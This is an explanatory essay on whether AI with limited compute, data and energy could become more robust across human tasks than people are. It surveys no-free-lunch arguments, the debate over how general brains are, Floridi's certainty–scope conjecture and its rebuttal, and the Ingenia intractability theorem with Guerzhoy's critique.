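# Can AI with limited resources become more robust across tasks than people are?

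## The claim and what would count for or against it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform people at many tasks, and chess programs have done so for decades. Some authors hold that no AI system will ever cope better than people do with the whole range of tasks and conditions people face, because every real machine has limited computing power, data and energy. Defenders of this claim usually argue for only part of it, for example with a theorem about learning or a test in which an AI system fails where a person would not.

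The claim that AI cannot surpass people is easily confused with the claims that AI cannot be perfect and that it is now worse than people in some respect. A proof that no system is perfect does not establish that AI cannot surpass people, and neither does a test on which today's systems do worse than people.

### Terms

A system is *resource-bounded* if it has finite computing power, memory, data, time and energy. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) describes such limits as a budget of compute, memory, number of samples, clock time and calls to outside tools. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions.) People are resource-bounded too. A student in an exam has one brain, what she has learned so far, and perhaps three hours.

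*Generality* is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn to do. A handyman who can fix a tap, hang a door and rewire a lamp has more generality than a piano tuner, however skilled the tuner is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats generality as a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise defines "general-purpose AI" as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, without specifying how wide. The ability to do a task now and the ability to learn it don't always go together. A tourist with a phrasebook can order dinner in Lisbon tonight, while a gifted linguist who has never heard Portuguese cannot, but may be fluent within a year.

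*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions change, whether by accident or because of an opponent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give the example of a system that reads out graduates' names from a table, with first names in one column and surnames in the next. If someone swaps the columns, a robust system still reads each name in the right order. *General robustness* is robustness across the broad range of tasks people face, so a system that copes with anything at a graduation but fails in a kitchen does not have it.

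*Reliability* means doing a task correctly on every attempt, with any failures being foreseeable and limited. A car that starts on only nine mornings out of ten is unreliable, even if conditions are the same every morning. If its brakes also fail without a warning light, that is a worse kind of unreliability, because the driver can't foresee the failure.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it later meets. A driver who learned in a flat, dry town experiences it on their first icy mountain road. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) explain that machine learning developers use the error on a sample of examples to estimate future error. This estimate is sound only if the future examples come from the same distribution, so a low error in training does not guarantee a low error after a shift.

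The *average case* is performance on the instances that usually occur, and the *worst case* is performance on the hardest possible instance. Lassiter and Bent give a formula for each. In both, N tasks are each tested under M changes of condition, and every trial is scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. The average measure is the mean over all N × M trials. The worst-case measure takes the lowest score for each task and averages these over the tasks. For example, if a user asks an assistant for tomorrow's appointments in three different wordings and gets the right answer to two of them, the assistant scores two thirds on that task by the average measure and zero by the worst-case measure. An opponent who can pick the wording will pick the one that fails, so tests against opponents come closer to the worst case than ordinary use does.

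### Three versions of the claim

The claim has at least three versions, and different evidence bears on each:

1. Impossibility: no finite machine, however large, can exceed people in general robustness.
2. Equal resources: no machine can do so on the energy, data and time that a person uses.
3. Plateau: present methods will level off near the human level.

The impossibility version of the claim covers every machine anyone could ever build. A single machine that coped better than people across tasks would refute it. No number of failures by existing systems can establish it, because the next machine might not fail, so it needs a proof or something close to a law of nature.

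Such a machine would not refute the equal-resources version of the claim if it drew as much power as a small town and had learned from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Testing that version requires counting energy and training examples on both sides, and people can disagree about what to count for humans. The human total could include twenty years of schooling, and even the evolution that shaped the brain. Including them makes the machine's use of resources look much smaller by comparison.

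The plateau version of the claim is a forecast. Evidence for it would be gains that shrink near human scores on many different tasks at once, while steady gains past those scores would count against it. It could also be true of current methods but false of later ones.

The impossibility version implies the equal-resources version, but not vice versa. A confirmed plateau would imply neither.

### Human-level and general intelligence

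All three versions compare machines with people, but Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that being as capable as a person is a different standard from being general. He imagines a company unveiling an AI that fails when you ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize your phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level and that most people cannot do those things either.

Yampolskiy starts from the definition that an agent is general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. He argues that programs can do some tasks that no unaided person can, such as predicting someone's age and smoking status from an image of the retina or recovering a password from the sound of typing. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun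 is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do. If other agents can learn tasks that people cannot, people are not general, and an AI confined to human domains and human capacity would be human-level without being general. For doubtful cases, Yampolskiy proposes estimating how fast people learn the task and checking whether 120 years would be enough. A later version, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), adds the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that since dogs smell odours we cannot, there may also be thoughts we cannot think.

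Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds that brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reply that real people have limited amounts of all three. The dispute is partly about whether the definition of generality should include what a brain could do with unlimited resources. It makes sense to exclude this here, because the claim is about systems with limited resources.

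Yampolskiy's distinction means that a machine could surpass people without being general by his definition, so a proof that nothing can be general would not show that machines can't exceed the human level. It also means that skill at tasks no person can learn, such as inferring smoking habits from an image of the retina, does not make a machine more robust at the tasks people do face. He concludes that the AI programs of 2020, combined into one agent, would outperform any single person on average across all possible problems, but this calls for the same caution because most possible problems never come up in anyone's life. He allows that the combined agent might still do worse than humanity as a whole, which raises the question of which people to compare AI with.

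### The choice of human baseline

The *human baseline* is the human performance an AI is compared with. Majumdar objects that "human" is not a well-defined standard, because people differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to include, how to combine abilities or what budget to allow. Whoever makes the comparison has to choose a standard, and that choice can decide whether the AI counts as more robust than people. The figures below are invented and give the percentage of attempts that succeed on four tasks.

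| Task | AI | Median person | Expert (an accountant) | Team with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a tax return | 95 | 60 | 95 | 95 |
| Translate a letter | 95 | 35 | 45 | 90 |
| Judge whether a rash needs a doctor | 90 | 65 | 70 | 95 |
| Reach an address when the main road is closed | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| **Average score** | **80** | **60** | **75** | **95** |
| **Worst score** | **40** | **35** | **45** | **90** |

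The AI has a higher average and a higher worst score than the median person, but the team beats it on both. It has a higher average than the accountant but a lower worst score. These averages count the four tasks as equally common. For a courier, closed roads might make up seven tasks in ten, and each of the other three one in ten. The AI's average would then fall to 56 and the median person's would rise to 72.

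Majumdar also defines a measure between the average and the worst score, which is the score an agent reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. If the tasks are again equally common and the share is three quarters, the AI scores 90 and the accountant 70. Leaving out each one's single worst task turns the AI's narrow loss on the worst score into a clear win.

In real comparisons, whether an AI counts as better than people can also depend on which people it is compared with. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that predicts world events, gives separate baselines for the public and for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at such predictions. On one set of questions, the public's error score was 0.1035 and the superforecasters' was 0.0740. An AI with a score of 0.09 would do better than the public but worse than the superforecasters.

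Comparing chess players only with other people makes it hard to see how low the human level is. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good only by that comparison. Computers play far better than he does.

A fair comparison therefore has to describe its human side in detail. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the summary statistic, the test conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a more demanding comparison, in which both sides share the same scope of tasks and built-in knowledge and are compared on how much experience each needs to reach a given level of skill. This suits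 the equal-resources version of the claim well, but is less suited to the impossibility version, which allows the machine any finite amount of experience.

### Who holds what

Four works come near the claim from different directions: the paper by Landgrebe and Smith, the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), and *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

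| Authors | Position | Difference from the full claim |
|---|---|---|
| van Rooij and colleagues | Building human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is possible in principle and infeasible in practice | Concerns matching human behaviour; a machine might be more robust than people without resembling them |
| Landgrebe and Smith | No machine will ever achieve AGI, because nobody can adequately model the systems that produce intelligence | Rests on missing models, and expressly not on speed or hardware |
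| Goldfeder and colleagues | Neither people nor machines are general; specialized AI can exceed people at tasks that matter | Expects superhuman performance |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interest | Covers certain tasks only, and accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep rising |

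None of the four defends the full claim that limited resources keep AI from becoming more robust than people across the tasks people face. Their arguments also can't simply be combined, because Goldfeder and colleagues expect machines to overtake people at one important task after another, while van Rooij and colleagues and Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines will even match human cognition as a whole. Their baselines differ too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people, "particularly teams", and especially those with simple automated tools. That baseline is close to the last column of the invented example and much harder to beat than the median person.

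### Three questions for every case

Each argument or measurement offered in support of the claim has to face the same three questions.

1. Does the premise limit people as well? Brains are finite, and they too learn from a limited number of examples. If a limit follows from finiteness alone, it applies to both sides, and some further reason has to show why machines should stop at or below the point people have reached.

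2. Does the conclusion concern the worst case or the tasks that occur? A problem can be hopeless in its hardest instances and easy in nearly all the instances anyone meets. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) raises this doubt about theorems on the difficulty of finding proofs: they would matter less if the cases mathematicians care about turned out to be much easier than the worst one.

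3. Does the argument place the limit at the human level, or only somewhere below perfection? No runner will ever cover a hundred metres in no time at all. That is a real limit, and it has no bearing on whether someone will beat the current record.

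## The no-free-lunch argument and the case for specialization

Several arguments against general machines start from the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert published it for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved it for search and optimization in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, no method of learning or searching does better than any other.

### A proof with three mushrooms

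Suppose a forager meets three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, and each is either edible or not, which gives eight possible combinations. The forager learns whether A and B are edible and has to guess whether C is. A "copier" guesses that C is like B, and a "contrarian" guesses the opposite.

| A edible? | B edible? | C edible? | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
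| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four rows out of eight, and no other rule can do better. The rows form four pairs that agree on A and B and differ on C. A learner sees the same evidence in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same guess in both and is right in exactly one. Randomizing doesn't help, because a learner that says "edible" 70% of the time has a 0.7 chance of being right in one row and a 0.3 chance in the other, which still averages one half.

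*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions assign each label, so every guess has a 1/k chance of being right. This count doesn't depend on computing power or energy, so a person and a machine with unlimited resources would both score 50% on the mushrooms.

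To beat chance, a learner needs an *inductive bias*, a preference for some functions over others before it sees any data. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with whole numbers from 0 to 18, where a function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations. Most people would guess that the function turns 0 into 0, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits equally well and turns 0 into 9.

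Experience can't supply the first bias either, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one fixed function on those 19 numbers, and it survives a day only if its function gives the right answer to that day's input. After three days, every survivor's function fits the data. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one in nineteen of these survivors will survive a new input on day four. Evolution therefore needed a bias from the start, and the human brain depends on one as much as any machine does.

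### From the theorem to specialization

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against generality as a goal for AI. They say that better performance requires assumptions suited to a particular class of problems, so a system for every computable task isn't feasible. Restating the point in terms of energy, they argue that a system that directs finite energy at a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, where each task's share approaches zero.

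The energy argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem holds even for learners with unlimited energy, and the energy argument needs no assumption about how common each possible function is. The energy argument is also much weaker when the list of tasks is finite. The tasks people face overlap, so the energy a system uses to learn to read helps it with both tax law and cooking. More energy can also make up for a longer list. A machine with a hundred times a person's energy could cover ten times as many tasks and still use ten times as much energy on each. The energy argument therefore applies to the equal-resources version of the claim but hardly at all to the impossibility version.

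Overlap between tasks can also cause *negative transfer*, where learning one task makes a system worse at another. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce its errors. Two tasks may require opposite changes to the same parameter or compete for the network's limited capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm has to be measured, and the answer may differ between pairs of tasks.

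Their other argument from limited resources concerns planning. Much of what people mean by an AI that can "do anything" is the ability to choose a sequence of actions. Standard formal versions of that problem are intractable in the worst case because a planner may have to consider so many situations. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world allow about a million combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. Goldfeder and colleagues say that an agent can still plan in practice if it deals with a restricted range of environments and goals, because it can exploit their structure to avoid the worst cases. They say that people do the same.

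Goldfeder and colleagues support the case for specialists with examples from biology and engineering. A generalist organism has traits suited to several environments, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, made large gains with a design and training built around that one task. They expect a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse than a specialist at each, unless it developed specialized parts internally.

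They don't conclude from this that AI must stay below human level. The goal they propose, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. Anyone who uses their premises to argue that machines must stay below people would need a further argument that this goal is out of reach. Majumdar offers a similar premise, a proof that finite resources rule out unlimited transfer between families of tasks. People also have finite resources, and their abilities fall short of unlimited transfer too.

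### The dispute over whether brains are general

The specialization paper continues a public dispute. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun told a podcast that human intelligence only seems general and is in fact highly specialized. As an example, he said people play chess badly because they lack the memory to search a broad tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

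Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch theorem's practical lesson that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it is learning. He claimed that the architecture of brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) could in theory let them learn anything computable, and described both as approximations of a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer. He also thought it mattered more that people invented chess, science and the 747 than that they play chess imperfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment, and that people can neither do that nor adapt to every computable task.

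Both sides therefore agree that real brains are specialized, and neither ranks machines below people. LeCun's main example is a game that machines play better than people, and Hassabis puts brains and AI models in the same category. LeCun did call predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, but that was because he thinks language models are the wrong route. His objection is a version of the plateau claim. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't support it, because it doesn't favour one architecture over another.

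### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the coin

Chollet had used the theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AIs design better AIs. He took the theorem to show that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He wrote that humans are specialized in being human, just as an octopus is specialized in being an octopus. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that using it to argue that AI is limited was "not a promising sign".

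Yudkowsky's own answer compares ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. If the true probability of heads is 0.73, Laplace's rule gets close to it within a couple of hundred flips, and it works equally well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person notices the cycle and predicts each flip.

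In this example, the broader learner's breadth leads to some extra errors early on, but the average number of extra errors per flip shrinks as the flips accumulate. The example therefore doesn't fit the view that a generalist has to be worse at everything indefinitely. If all sequences of flips were equally likely, no rule would do better on average than always predicting a 50% chance of heads. But the real world has patterns, and Yudkowsky ranks learners by how many of those patterns they can learn.

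Chollet doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would learn to use it. Yudkowsky allowed that the part of the brain that controls movement might be as rigid as the fixed rule, but thought it might instead resemble Laplace's rule starting with 72 heads and 26 tails already on record. That learner also starts at 0.73, but after a thousand flips of the 7% coin, its estimate would fall to about 0.13. He added that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to fly aircraft, and that people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon.

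This reply shows that the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence, at least if "general" means broad across the problems the world presents. It leaves open how far a learner that can be built could surpass people. Solomonoff induction is at the top of Yudkowsky's ranking, but no computer can carry it out.

### Why favour simple explanations?

The reply that the world has patterns also leaves a gap. People know about these patterns from experience, and the counting argument against the evolving creatures also applies to lessons from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues try to close this gap without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

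They start with Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible computer programs. A program that takes L bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. They score predictors by log loss, which is measured in bits. If a predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, the penalty is one bit, and if it gave 1/8, the penalty is three. The mixture gives every sequence at least 2^(−L) times the probability that any L-bit program gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss is at most L bits more than the program's. For a 100-bit program, the difference is at most 100 bits in total, whether the mixture makes a thousand predictions or a billion.

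However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so anyone can present any preference as a preference for simplicity by choosing a suitable language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to the information a learner already has. *Hamlet* is a long text, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. Likewise, an AI with an internet connection can fetch a large library of code with a short command, but it can't get next year's share prices that way.

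They then prove a limit on how far this idealized predictor can fall behind a rival. Let q be the background information, x the data to be predicted and p the rival's code. Then:

loss of the idealized predictor − loss of the rival ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant

The term MI^q(p : x) is the information about x that p contains and q lacks. A rival can outperform the idealized predictor by a wide margin only if its code already contains some of this information, and a further theorem shows that no small program can create it. The idealized predictor is not guaranteed to be accurate. It would fail if the future had no pattern, but so would every realistic alternative.

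This answers the no-free-lunch theorem for a predictor with infinite computing power, but it helps a resource-bounded system much less. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for every computable predictor there is another, about equally fast, that confidently makes the opposite prediction, and on some data the original falls behind it without limit. They leave open the trade-off between computing time and data. They cite early evidence that real neural networks lean toward simple explanations, including a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. So a trade-off may well remain for finite learners, but nobody has derived its size, and it applies to brains too.

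Even a learner with a good bias may not be robust to distribution shift, because it can still see the wrong examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove that however few candidate rules a learner considers, and however much training data it gets, some way of dividing the inputs between training and testing makes it fail for some rule. Suppose there are three candidate rules, infinitely many inputs and yes-or-no answers. At least two of the rules must agree on any given input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If a teacher drew every training example from those inputs, the learner could never tell the two rules apart, even though they differ elsewhere. A structured world doesn't remove this problem unless the training examples also reveal the relevant structure. But the result concerns the worst possible teacher and requires the learner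 to find exactly the right rule. A human pupil with the same teacher would have the same problem.

### Floridi's trade-off between certainty and scope

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a limit that concerns reliability directly. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, lists the no-free-lunch theorem among its supports, alongside the difficulty of proving complex software correct. He contrasts a pocket calculator, which is faultless within a tiny domain, with a language model such as GPT-4, which accepts almost any text and sometimes errs. For an AI system M with a set of possible inputs I and a set of possible outputs O, he defines:

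- certainty: C(M) = 1 − the highest probability of error on any input in I
- scope: S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the set. The conjecture is that C(M) × S(M) ≤ k for every "sufficiently expressive" system, where k is a single constant between 0 and 1. A system with perfect certainty could then have a scope of at most k, and any system with a wider scope would sometimes err, whatever its training. Floridi credits a colleague with finding errors in an earlier formulation and suspects the trade-off is an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

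Immediato (2025), in *Epistemic Trade-Off*, objected that engineers couldn't apply the inequality because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and that the certainty of a deployed system depends partly on the people and conditions around it. Immediato's later paper, *No Universal Hyperbola* (2025), disproves the inequality as published for both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the version where no valid program may be the beginning of another, every program has at least one bit, so every system has a scope of at least 2. But a system with a certainty of 1/2 or more, such as the pocket calculator, would need a scope below 2 to satisfy the inequality.

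For the other version, Immediato constructs a counterexample from a system that matches its specification on a finite set of inputs. One such device answers input 0 with one random thousand-digit number and input 1 with another, and its specification defines those numbers as the correct answers. Its certainty is 1 and its scope is almost certainly above 6,000 bits, far more than k. Floridi could exclude such devices as insufficiently expressive, but Immediato argues that this would also exclude the finite systems that motivated the conjecture.

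The device exposes a fault in the definition of scope. Two random numbers count as a wide scope, but the set of all texts up to a million characters long counts as a narrow one, because a few lines of code can list them all. A better definition might support Floridi's intuition, which Immediato himself finds compelling, but it still wouldn't help compare machines with people. A person who is sure to get even one question wrong, out of all the questions anyone could ask, has a certainty of 0 on this measure. Nearly any AI system with a comparably wide range also has a certainty of 0, so the measure can't rank them.

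### Specialists behind a router

If specialists perform best, a developer could build many of them and add a router, a component that sends each task to the right one. Some large language models already do this internally by sending inputs to different subsets of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues see such models as an acknowledgement that uniform, shared parameters have limits. For important applications, they recommend combining the strongest specialists into larger systems and deliberately engineering how those specialists coordinate.

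The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to such a system, since the router and the specialists together are one learner and would average 50% on the mushrooms. But the system avoids much of the disadvantage of breadth. Separate parameters reduce negative transfer, though they also give up some of the benefit of shared learning. The energy used on each task need not grow with the number of specialists, because most of them are inactive at any time, but the resources needed to train and store them do grow.

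A router can also send a task to the wrong specialist. Suppose, with invented figures, that each specialist succeeds on 95% of tasks in its own field and 20% outside it, and that the router chooses correctly 90% of the time. The system then succeeds on 87.5% of tasks. If unfamiliar conditions cut the router's accuracy to 60%, the system's success rate falls to 65%, even though no specialist has become worse. Tasks for which no specialist exists are harder still. Routing therefore reduces the resources needed for broad skill but does not ensure robustness. Human organizations also get much of their breadth from specialists, and they have the same problem when, for example, a patient reaches the wrong hospital department.

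### The human home advantage

If specialists perform best in their own domain, people may have an advantage over machines, because the claim concerns the tasks people face, and evolution and culture have specialized people for many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues invoke Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people. Evolution shaped people to move around, but not to play chess.

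People's evolved advantage varies by task, however. Evolution did not prepare them to check tax returns or weigh medical statistics, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized AI to do best where human judgement is systematically wrong. A model can also acquire some human specialization by training on human writing, which contains information that people took centuries to collect. People's advantage looks most secure in physical tasks such as walking and handling objects. Even there, to establish that AI could not do much better than people, someone would have to show that evolution has already found nearly the best design that a given supply of energy allows.

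## Two theorems said to limit what AI can match

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to every learner, however fast. Two later theorems compare machines with people. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can learn from examples to behave like a person in a feasible amount of time. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that if an AI system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, those people can solve some problem that the system can't.

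### Intractable problems

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A problem is *tractable* if some polynomial-time method solves it and *intractable* otherwise.

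Some problems seem hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Suppose a salesman wants to know whether any route through a list of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Checking one route only requires adding up distances, but the number of possible routes grows very quickly as the list gets longer. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most experts expect that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. A theorem that a problem is intractable because it is NP-hard depends on this conjecture or a closely related one.

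The usual way to prove that a new problem is hard is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone with a fast method for the new problem could use it to solve an old problem quickly. If the old problem has no fast method, then the new one doesn't either.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of what people do. They give her ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that exists or ever will, and human thought is assumed to be a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, she has to find a description L_A, no longer than K, of an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies:

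Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D_n

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones |
| D | The distribution that produces pairs of situations and human behaviours |
| D_n | The same distribution for situations of length n |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| B_s | The behaviours that a person might show in situation s |
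| A(s) | The behaviour that the algorithm produces in situation s |
| L_A | The program text that describes A |
| K | The longest program the engineer has room to store |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A has to beat chance |
| δ(n) | The required probability that learning produces such an A |

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The two margins can be small, but each has to be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose one behaviour in four is human-like in every situation, n is 100, and both margins are 1/n². Then A's behaviour has to be human-like only 25.01% of the time, and the engineer's method has to find such an A only once in 10,000 attempts. This requirement is very weak, so a proof that nobody can meet it would be a striking result.

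But the bar measures resemblance to people. If a chess program finds a winning move that no person would play, that move isn't in B_s, so it counts as a failure.

### The Ingenia theorem

The old problem in this reduction is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It involves strings x of length n, each with a label y that is either 0 or 1. The solver can sample as many labelled strings as it has time for and knows that one of two cases holds:

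1. Some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right label.
2. No program of length at most k gives the right label with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n).

The solver has to say which case it is. If n is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, the advantage over coin-flipping in case 2 is at most 1/2^100, or less than one in 10^30. Telling a perfect program from no useful program is still hard, because a short program can produce labels that look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the program, and there are about 2^k programs to try. Van Rooij and colleagues base their claim that this problem is intractable on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.

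Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a polynomial-time method, M, for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human-like behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 1/2.
2. Run M on sampled examples to get a program A.
3. Test A on fresh examples and record its score.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
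5. Answer "case 1" if that program clearly beats chance, and "case 2" otherwise.

In case 1, a good program exists, and each run of M finds one with a probability of at least δ(n). If that probability is 1%, the chance that 500 runs all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. In case 2, no program of the permitted length has a real advantage, and with enough fresh examples, a program is very unlikely to score well by luck. Every step takes polynomial time, so M would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

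They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that doesn't approximate human behaviour. They also apply this to language, perception and reasoning separately, because each deals with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece doesn't help, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole.

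Van Rooij and colleagues also say the theorem predicts a familiar pattern, in which AI systems look human-like in loose tests and much less so in rigorous ones. But any imperfect imitation would produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence that the theorem is relevant. They add that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but its error rate could still be very low. There are about 10^30 situations of length 100, so a system that errs in one in a billion of them still errs in about 10^21.

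### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof doesn't establish the claim about people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he traces the error to the letter D, which first stands for the distribution of human behaviour and then, in the reduction, for whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle involves. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from people. If it works on human data but not on the puzzle, the reduction fails at step 2.

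The proof does work if M has to learn from every distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, as the appendix to the original paper assumes. But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns from examples, and it shows that some patterns are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy points out that this has been well known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on the theory of learning.

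To show the problem, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. The mathematics stays the same because the proof uses no facts about people. The proof would therefore imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although machines have done it. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler task: telling images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from images above it. The same reasoning would imply that learning this task is intractable too.

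Human behaviour provides another counterexample. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word predicts what people type far better than a random choice from the dictionary. A program that predicts typing this well and guesses at random in every other situation still beats chance overall. If typing made up 1% of situations at every n, the program's advantage wouldn't shrink towards zero as n grows, which is all the formal definition requires. So human behaviour can't be one of the distributions that are unlearnable by the theorem's standard. A proof about people would need a stricter standard, and it would have to define what meets that standard.

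Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about *satisfiability*, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes", and the question is whether any guest list meets all of them. SAT is NP-hard in general, but if every condition mentions at most two guests, a fast method always finds the answer. Showing that a particular list of conditions is hard therefore requires looking at those conditions, just as showing that human behaviour is hard to learn requires using facts about human behaviour.

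### Could someone repair the proof?

According to Guerzhoy, the original paper and a social media post by van Rooij both suggest the start of an answer, which is that D isn't completely arbitrary because a computer has to be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since a distribution can meet it and still be full of strings that no person would produce. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, photographs have regular patterns, and people playing chess mostly make legal moves.

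A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", because a reduction can't connect a puzzle to something nobody has defined. It would also have to account for inductive bias, since a learner whose assumptions suit human data might succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right assumptions, but says no one has proved that finding them is impossible.

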